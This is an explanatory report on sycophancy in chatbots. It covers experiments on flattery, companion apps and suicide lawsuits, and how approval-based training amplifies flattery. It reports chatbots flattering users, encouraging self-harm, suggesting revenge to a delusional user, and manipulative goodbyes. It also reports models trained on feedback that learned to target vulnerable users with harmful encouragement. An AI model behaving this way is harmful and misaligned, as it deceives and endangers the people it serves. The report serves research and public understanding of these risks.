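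People felt more understood by the flattering version than by the others, and they felt better after talking to it. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. Users of the flattering version became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. Their remaining preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people who used the neutral version.

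Users of the flattering version were also less satisfied with their social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people and felt about equally well understood by them. They showed no clear difference in general mood or willingness to admit they might be wrong.

The researchers suggest that people became less satisfied because the chatbot set a new standard. Users of the neutral version rated other people 0.56 points higher than the chatbot at understanding them, but the gap was only 0.13 points among users of the flattering version. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just used a flattering chatbot expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18). But the researchers did not randomly vary how understood people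 felt, so the explanation remains uncertain.

The difference in social satisfaction is small, at 0.20 standard deviations. The researchers preregistered this measure as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than their primary outcomes. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the difference would grow or fade.

The neutral version is also an unusual comparison, because most chatbots are not like it. The researchers had a second AI step remove any validating language from its replies, which presumably removed deserved encouragement along with flattery. Its advice was also less self-focused, so the difference may have arisen because it improved people's social lives, not because flattery harmed them. Comparing the flattering version with no chatbot would better test whether flattery leaves people worse off.

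Flattery did not have clearly stronger effects on people who already trusted AI advice or had weaker social ties. That counts against the idea that it affects only unusually trusting or isolated people, although studies need very large samples to detect such differences.

### When flattering advice still informs

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides some of the best evidence against the more pessimistic view. It compared a flattering chatbot with no chatbot. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chat for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, chat with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning, or decide without a chatbot.

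The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the arguments it gave supported the user's leaning. Yet people moved away from their leaning after talking to it. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22. When the researchers described the experiment to 249 experts, 82% predicted the gap would widen.

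With the more flattering version of the chatbot, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as they were without a chatbot. The extra flattery seems to have cancelled out the influence of the advice, but it didn't push people to extremes.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect a chatbot to agree with them and discount its agreement, so they can still learn from the facts and objections it offers. On questions with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

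These results may not apply to quarrels. A chatbot can tell someone how to calculate a return on an investment, but it has only their side of an argument with their sister. People also have a stronger motive to believe flattery about their own conduct. And some of the decisions have no correct answer, such as how much to give to a stranger, so moving away from a first leaning isn't clearly an improvement.

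### Do people prefer flattery?

Many people prefer a flattering chatbot, at least when they talk about personal problems. In another experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots that weren't labeled as such. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the roughly one third expected by chance.

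People who chose the flattering chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice doesn't show that they would keep using it, because three exchanges are too few to find out whether its advice works. And 45% preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them.

There also seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann found that participants rated the more flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already sycophantic. Participants were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the more flattering one again, though that difference could be due to chance. The decisions in the study were mostly about money and estimates, and people may want more reassurance about a break-up than about an investment.

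### Where support becomes flattery

Wanting validation is reasonable, and people look to their friends for it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people valued care and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI. Someone whose partner has treated them badly may need to hear that they didn't deserve it. Reassurance may also help people who are too ashamed to think about their own part in a quarrel. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) says that agreement, reassurance or positive feedback "alone does not establish sycophancy".

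Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, separate how a chatbot responds to people's feelings from how it judges their claims. In their example, a team leader is frustrated because a colleague missed a deadline and suspects the delay was deliberate. A supportive reply acknowledges the frustration but explains that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

A chatbot is sycophantic when its judgment follows the user's wishes instead of the evidence. The chatbot would be sycophantic if it agreed that the colleague did it on purpose just because the team leader wants to hear that, or if it gave a fair answer and then changed it when the team leader said, "I need you to take my side." But if the team leader produces a message in which the colleague admits to the plan, the chatbot should agree.

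Sympathy is harder to separate from agreement when a feeling depends on a claim. If someone writes that they are hurt because a friend ignored them at a party, replying "anyone would be hurt after being ignored" offers sympathy but also accepts that the friend ignored them. It would be more careful to say that the evening sounds painful and ask what happened. Friends make this mistake too, but they may know both people and have seen how similar quarrels turned out.

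Trying to avoid flattery can make a chatbot cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed eight models to prioritise accuracy, all of them became less sycophantic but ignored or misrepresented users' feelings more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64% of the sycophancy tests under ordinary instructions and 7% under the accuracy instructions, while its failure rate on tests of emotional support rose from 5.5% to 42%.

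The researchers then wrote instructions that asked for both honesty and warmth, and tried them on four of the models. Sycophancy fell by about half or more, and the models' replies were no less warm than before. The improvement might be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers had tuned the instructions to their own test. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot can support people without flattering them.

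### How much do current chatbots flatter?

Chatbots still often flatter users who press them. Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user send each model five messages, pushing back or appealing for support. Under ordinary instructions, failure rates on the sycophancy tests ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27%. About a third of the failures were severe. Most came after the first reply, so a test with a single message would miss them.

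These rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and if a DeepSeek model failed only one, they kept the version it failed.

Measured rates of sycophancy are lower in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude, the company's chatbot, what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Another Claude model graded the conversations, and it may share some of the chatbot's blind spots.

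A model that sides with a user whom Reddit condemned may have laxer standards than Reddit, which could be mistaken for flattery. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) avoided this problem by presenting 1,000 conflicts from both sides. In one version of a conflict, a 15-year-old was angry that their mother had gone out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other, the mother asked whether she had been wrong to go. If a model tells both of them they did nothing wrong, it is agreeing with whoever asks.

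Klem and Peters tested each model through its public app and through its API, the connection that developers use to build software and researchers usually use for tests.

| Model | Sided with both people, API | Sided with both people, public app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four models flattered more in their apps, so ordinary users may encounter more flattery than most published tests suggest. Companies often instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, which might explain the difference, but Klem and Peters could not identify the cause. They also asked the models for only a verdict, without an explanation. In a normal reply, the models might have told the mother that she had done nothing wrong but her child had a point.

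Some newer models flatter less than the ones they replaced. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though slightly more likely to be discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

Conlon and Schwardmann gave their decision tasks to 102 other models, and every one offered more arguments for the option the user was leaning toward than against it. The imbalance has shown no clear trend since 2024. But they counted only the arguments in each model's first reply, so they would have missed any improvement in how models respond to a user who insists.

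## Can a companion chatbot prevent or cause a mental health crisis?

A companion chatbot can probably either prevent or cause a mental health crisis, depending on the person and on how the chatbot replies. Thirty students in one survey said Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide, and several families are suing because they believe a chatbot contributed to a death. These accounts can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of crises overall.

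### Thirty students who credited Replika

The best-known evidence that a companion chatbot can prevent a crisis comes from Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*. In late 2021 they recruited the 1,006 students mentioned earlier by emailing randomly chosen Replika users. Thirty, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that Replika had at least once been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

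The true number may be higher, because these thirty raised the subject without being asked. But they can't know what would have happened without the app. Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, and the worst of a crisis often passes within hours, so some of the thirty would probably have survived anyway. To estimate how many, researchers would need to follow people in similar distress who didn't have Replika.

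The survey also excluded anyone who felt worse and deleted the app within a month, and it could not include anyone who had died. A chatbot that harmed as many people as it saved could still produce results like these. Maples and colleagues themselves warn about selection bias.

The thirty students were no lonelier than the others, but more of them reported depression (23% compared with 6%), and they were more likely to see Replika as human-like. Seeing it as human-like may have made its support more effective, or they may have come to see it that way because it helped them.

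It's also unclear which part of Replika helped. The app combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists, and it immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. That referral, rather than companionship, may have saved some of the thirty.

### How chatbots reply to people in crisis

Later evidence is mixed. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study by Pichowicz and colleagues in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis. The review suggests that chatbots help mainly indirectly, by easing loneliness and helping people manage their emotions. It cites a trial in which Woebot, a therapeutic chatbot rather than a companion, reduced depression by 0.44 standard deviations in two weeks. That reduction doesn't show that the chatbot prevents suicide.

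About 0.6% of American adults attempt suicide in a given year, so a trial that measured attempts directly would have to be very large. Researchers would need to follow roughly 36,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in that rate. They would need fewer if they recruited only people at high risk.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that they had suffered psychological harm. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66% of these cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

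These people were in the study because something had gone wrong, so the rates don't apply to ordinary users. Where the model could be identified, most conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced.

A chatbot can urge someone to follow a safety plan, but Grohol points out that general chatbots can't contact the emergency services or check whether the person followed the plan.

### What the families allege

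Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app had drawn her son into an intense, sexualised relationship and had failed to respond properly when he mentioned suicide. Character.AI argued that its chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the claims proceed.

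The judge also treated the app as a product when considering claims about its design. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) explains that product liability law then applies, and in most US states it can make a company liable for a defect even if the company was careful. Other courts may disagree, because they have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Either way, families would have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death.

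In January 2026 Garcia and the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle, but did not disclose the terms. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, still listed the case as active in February. Companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, so a settlement would not establish that Character.AI caused Setzer's death.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son towards suicide, and that OpenAI could have blocked conversations about self-harm, as it blocked requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

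OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

Both accounts could be largely true. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still make matters worse with its other replies. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts would show that he was already at risk, but a bad reply is most likely to harm people who are at risk.

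In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026)). According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, five of the first eight suits concern deaths, including those of a 17-year-old, a 48-year-old man and Raine. Four of those five also allege that OpenAI broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

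In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT's design contributed to his suicide. A state case concerns his mother's death. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge refused to halt the federal case while the state case continued. The ruling did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to either death.

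Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so in October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Their cases therefore depend on what the company told the public as well as on what ChatGPT did to its users.

Private plaintiffs filed five more suits in the same week as the eight states. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father believes ChatGPT convinced the boy that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The families were still fighting their cases in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). None of the rulings described here decides whether a chatbot caused a death.

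### A small share of 800 million people

In October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, OpenAI estimated how many of them show signs of serious trouble in a given week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
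| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups may overlap, so adding them could count some people more than once. Multiplying the weekly counts by 52 wouldn't give a yearly total either, because many of the same people probably appear week after week.

The estimates also depend on software that detects rare signs in a vast number of conversations. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 as suicidal, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. It could also miss people who use euphemisms. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, researchers confirmed 69 of the 81 messages that a language model had labelled as expressing suicidal thoughts, but only 82 of the 133 it had labelled as expressing violent thoughts.

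Even accurate figures wouldn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In the US, about 5% of adults seriously consider suicide in a given year, and more than 1% make a plan. Roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, which is one of several conditions that involve psychosis. With 800 million users, many would show these signs in any week even if ChatGPT had no effect on mental health.

By these figures, even if ChatGPT responded well to 99% of the people showing signs of suicidal planning, 12,000 people a week would get a poor response.

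### How a delusional spiral could develop

Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that stay fixed despite conflicting evidence. In a delusional spiral, a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's false claims. For example, a user might suggest they have found a flaw in modern physics. The chatbot praises the idea and adds to it, and the user takes the praise as evidence and makes a bolder claim. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, which now contains more text that presents the idea as true.

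About half of the 19 people whose logs the researchers examined had developed pseudoscientific theories about subjects such as faster-than-light travel. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that their insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP [intellectual property]".

The paper also cites simulations of how sycophancy might lead to delusional beliefs. A simple version of such a model uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence:

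odds that the idea is true = starting odds × (*p* ÷ *q*)ⁿ

Here *p* is how often the adviser agrees with true ideas, *q* is how often it agrees with false ones, and *n* is the number of times it has agreed. In the earlier example about quarrels, the friend agreed with 90% of true ideas and 20% of false ones, so each agreement multiplies the odds by 4.5. The flatterer agreed with 95% of true ideas and 90% of false ones, so each agreement multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

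Suppose someone gives their theory a 1% chance of being right, and the flatterer agrees with it five times. If they trust the flatterer as much as the friend, they will end up 95% sure, when they should be about 1.3% sure. The formula also treats each agreement as a separate opinion, which is wrong when the same chatbot is repeating itself.

The model helps explain why most people who use a flattering chatbot don't become delusional. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants seemed to discount a chatbot's agreement, so each agreement would shift their beliefs only slightly. People can also test their ideas or show them to a sceptical friend. The risk is probably greatest for people who strongly trust the chatbot and have nobody else to ask.

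Long conversations give a spiral more time to develop. In the logs, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages might keep people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also be more likely to prompt them.

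*DelusionEval* (2026) tested current models on 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and found that the models still showed behaviour characteristic of those spirals. The study tests whether a model will pull back from a conversation that has already gone wrong. It can't show how often models start such conversations, or how their replies would affect a user.

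### What would have happened without the chatbot?

A delusion may lead to heavy chatbot use rather than result from it. People in the early stages of mania often sleep little and write a great deal, so a month of all-night chatbot conversations could be a symptom. People have also long included new technology in their delusions. A study from 1919 described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Unlike that imaginary machine, a chatbot can reply to a person and agree with their delusion.

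People who use companion apps may already be more vulnerable than other people, so they might have more crises even if the apps had no effect. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed a network of Reddit forums linked by shared users in 2022 and 2023. Of the links between AI companion forums and other forums, 40.8% were to mental health forums and 24.5% were to forums about human relationships.

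Clinical records offer some evidence beyond the cases that reach journalists and lawyers. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and colleagues, who found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But these notes can't show whether the patients would have become ill without the chatbot.

Transcripts can provide stronger evidence than timing alone. One of the 19 users believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and had killed his AI girlfriend. He could hardly have developed that delusion without a chatbot. He might have developed a different delusion, but this one gave him a reason to threaten the company's employees. When he talked about killing them, the chatbot suggested that he first try to bring the girlfriend back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

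Chatbots' effect on suicide is especially hard to judge from individual cases. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect, and many of them would have talked to it beforehand. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. In either case, some families would find transcripts that horrified them, and some users would say that ChatGPT had saved their lives.

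## How does training on user approval work against users?

Training on user approval can turn users' slight preference for flattery into a chatbot that flatters nearly everyone. It also rewards whatever people like during a conversation, while any effect on their wellbeing may take weeks to show. Experiments and OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong in April 2025 support several parts of this explanation. But people often approve of replies for being helpful, so training on approval doesn't always make a chatbot more flattering.

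### How a small preference grows

Developers start with a model that can already hold a conversation. The best-known kind of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then has three steps:

1. People compare replies to the same message. Suppose someone skipped their sister's birthday dinner and asks whether that was wrong. Reply A tells them they were right to put themselves first. Reply B asks what they told their sister and says she may be hurt. Raters pick the reply they think is better.
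2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score, *r*, and developers adjust it until the replies people tend to choose get the higher scores.
3. Developers adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the mathematics of these steps. Reward models usually rest on this formula:

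chance that a rater prefers A to B = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

Here σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), which converts any difference in scores into a chance between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. In theory, the third step then ends with a chatbot that follows this rule:

chance of a reply after tuning ∝ chance before tuning × exp(*r* ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β is the strength of the penalty. When β is small, training can move the chatbot far from the original to raise its score.

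Suppose raters prefer the flattering reply 60% of the time. Under the formula, that means the flattering reply scores about 0.405 higher. If β is 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by exp(0.405 ÷ 0.1), or about 58. A chatbot that flattered half the time before tuning would then flatter about 58 times out of 59, or 98% of the time.

| How often raters prefer flattery | Flattering replies after tuning, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
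|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 2% |
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

The share of flattering replies grows because tuning favors the highest-scoring reply instead of reproducing the raters' mix of opinions. Four in ten raters wanted the candid reply, but users who agree with them will hardly ever get it. The top row shows that the same process almost eliminates flattery if most raters dislike it.

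In real training, flattering replies don't all get the same score, and developers stop well short of the theoretical end point. Shapira and colleagues also show that tuning changes little when the original model almost always gives the same kind of answer, because there are then almost no replies of the other kind to choose from.

Raters can even choose flattery in most comparisons without giving it a higher average score. Suppose flattering replies win nine comparisons with 55% of the votes each time and lose a tenth with only 5%. Each win adds 0.20 to their lead and the loss subtracts 2.94, so they end up behind. Gentle tuning would then make the chatbot flatter less.

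Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken guess to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the guess and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the chatbot more sycophantic on the questions where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

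These questions had right answers, which gave raters some reason to prefer a correction. A rater who reads about the missed birthday dinner has heard only one side and can't look up who was at fault, so raters may choose flattery more often in cases like that.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message judges the reply, since that person holds the mistaken belief. If they are right, approval from users is a riskier signal than approval from paid raters, because users always judge replies to their own messages.

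### Approval tonight, wellbeing next month

Even a perfect record of what users like would leave out what happens to them later. Suppose a woman argues with her sister, and a chatbot tells her "you were right to put yourself first", so she gives the reply a thumbs-up. If the sisters have stopped speaking a month later, the thumbs-up is still in the training data. Collecting ratings early also favours warm chatbots, whose extra appeal in Kirk and colleagues' trial was greatest in the first conversation.

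Developers can't easily replace the thumbs-up with a wellbeing score. A person who gets ten replies a day will have read 280 in four weeks, and a single score on the WHO-5 wellbeing questionnaire at the end can't show which ones helped, or whether the improvement came from a new job. Companies have trouble even with simpler delayed measures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes retention, the share of users still active after a set time, as the measure companies often want to improve. Testing it is expensive because the same people have to keep the same chatbot for the whole period, whereas companies can collect reactions to single replies immediately, for free and in huge numbers.

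### Training on continued chatting

Irvine and colleagues studied Chai, a companion app with millions of users. Their study is early and its chatbot was far weaker than today's, but it describes unusually openly how a company trained on engagement. They took millions of real conversations, labelled each reply by what the user did next, such as whether they carried on chatting or pressed a button to get a different reply, and trained a reward model to predict those labels. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers didn't retrain the chatbot itself.

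Simply showing users the highest-scoring of four replies can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal. If half of the chatbot's replies are flattering and the reward model always scores those higher, users will see a flattering reply 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), because that is how often at least one of the four is flattering.

The researchers assigned new users to different versions of the system for 30 days and compared them with users whose chatbot had no reward model:

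| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will carry on chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer, but the version that lengthened them most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. Avoiding replies that people disliked improved retention more, which suggests that some of the improvement came from making the product better and not just more habit-forming. Each retention figure is uncertain by four or five points, and the researchers didn't measure whether anyone was better off.

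A system like this could learn manipulative goodbyes without anyone writing them. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, people wrote far more after a hint that there was one more thing to say than after an ordinary goodbye, so a reward model that predicts whether users will reply would score the hint higher. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such messages are a design choice, since the wellness app Flourish had none. Developers may have chosen only what to reward. But De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative goodbyes less often on Chai than on four of the other apps, so training on engagement can't be the whole explanation.

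### Training on hearts

A more recent experiment at Meta used a signal closer to approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on the heart reactions people gave to replies from the company's chatbot. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They then tuned a Llama model on a mix of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and tested three versions on real users.

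The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them, or about 28 extra per 100,000 replies, since people react to only about one reply in a thousand. The biggest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Average helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by 16%, and safety scores also fell. With a lighter weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%.

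People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, and the tuned model began to say goodbye too early. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and sometimes it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. Both versions tuned on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, when a user said their day was going badly, the original model ended its reply by asking what was on their mind. The reply that scored better on hearts ended with reassurance and a list of resources.

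Training on hearts therefore tended to end conversations, whereas Chai's method prolonged them. "Approval" covers signals that push a chatbot in different directions, and the result for one signal doesn't show how training on the other would affect users. In both cases, the chatbot learned whatever went along with the signal, including habits that helped nobody. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused a request.

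### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Within two days OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

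OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong. OpenAI tunes its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This change and others had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

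The same bias affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI let a small number of users try it, and they seemed to like it. The model also did well on standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company went with the users' reactions, which are a poor check on a model that has learned to win approval, and later called this "the wrong call".

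OpenAI's update is the closest thing to a public case of approval data causing harm at scale, but it wasn't an experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and hasn't shown that the update would have been fine without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It called its explanation an early assessment. The model also flattered users before the update. Cheng and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 already sided with people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong.

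OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to treat personality problems as a reason to block a release, even when users' reactions look good.

### Singling out a few users

The GPT-4o update was easy to notice because it flattered people in general. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a case that is harder to notice, in which only a few users reward bad conduct. They trained small models of the time on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, these users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about temptations such as drugs, violence or theft. Some users, whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot,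 gave it good ratings for encouraging them to give in, while the others gave it good ratings for sound advice.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Tuning leads to this because a model earns the most reward by giving each kind of user what they rate highly, and treating the 2% differently doesn't reduce its reward from the other 98%.

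Ordinary checks would probably miss this. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with such users as 2% of the total scored no worse than before training. A company that read 100 randomly chosen conversations would see about two from the affected group.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem and only partly succeeded. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up up to three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. But in one setting, the chatbot had to book travel with a booking system that failed. The filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming it had made the booking, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip instead.

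The study's weak point is its simulated users, which the researchers instructed to reward harmful encouragement. Real people who are tempted by drugs may rarely give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that urges them on. The study shows that a model can find and exploit a small group of users who reward such encouragement if one exists, but not how many real users would do so. The result matters most for companion chatbots, which often remember each user and so have more information to recognise them by.

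### Warmth can bring flattery with it

Training on approval may also increase flattery indirectly, by making chatbots warmer. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, and tested them on medical questions, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

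On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and about 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who felt down said they thought the Earth was flat. The original model corrected them, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. The paper's headline figure, an increase of 10 to 30 points, is higher than the 7.4-point average on plain questions.

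The researchers checked several other explanations for the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on one test, so they hadn't simply become less capable. Retraining alone doesn't explain the errors either, because accuracy stayed about the same or improved when the researchers trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies.

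The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* found a trade-off between warmth and reliability without using feedback or preference training. The researchers suspect that models learn it from human writing, in which people who are being kind often avoid contradicting each other. Kirk and colleagues' steering method also made a model more sycophantic as it became warmer, so the result is less likely to depend on one technique.

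A company could therefore get a more flattering chatbot without rewarding flattery. If users give hearts to cheerful replies, as they did at Meta, tuning will make the chatbot more cheerful and may also make it agree more with false beliefs. But Pulipaka and colleagues reduced sycophancy through instructions without making replies colder. Ibrahim and colleagues tested factual questions, so the size of the effect on personal advice is unknown.

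### How trust could close the loop

The flattery that results from training could also feed further training, because a flattered user may trust the chatbot more, use it more and so supply more approval for the next round. Cheng and colleagues describe a similar cycle, and Irvine and colleagues planned to use Chai's newest conversations to retrain both the chatbot and its reward model in turn.

| Link in the loop | Evidence | How well tested |
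|---|---|---|
| Flattery raises trust | Cheng and colleagues found more trust in a flattering chatbot's competence and integrity | Randomised, but the comparison was a critical chatbot |
| Trust raises use | People told that GPT-3 cared about them trusted it more and were keener to talk to it again | Randomised for intentions, not for actual use |
| Use supplies more approval data | Follows automatically wherever a company trains on its users' reactions | Depends on company policy |
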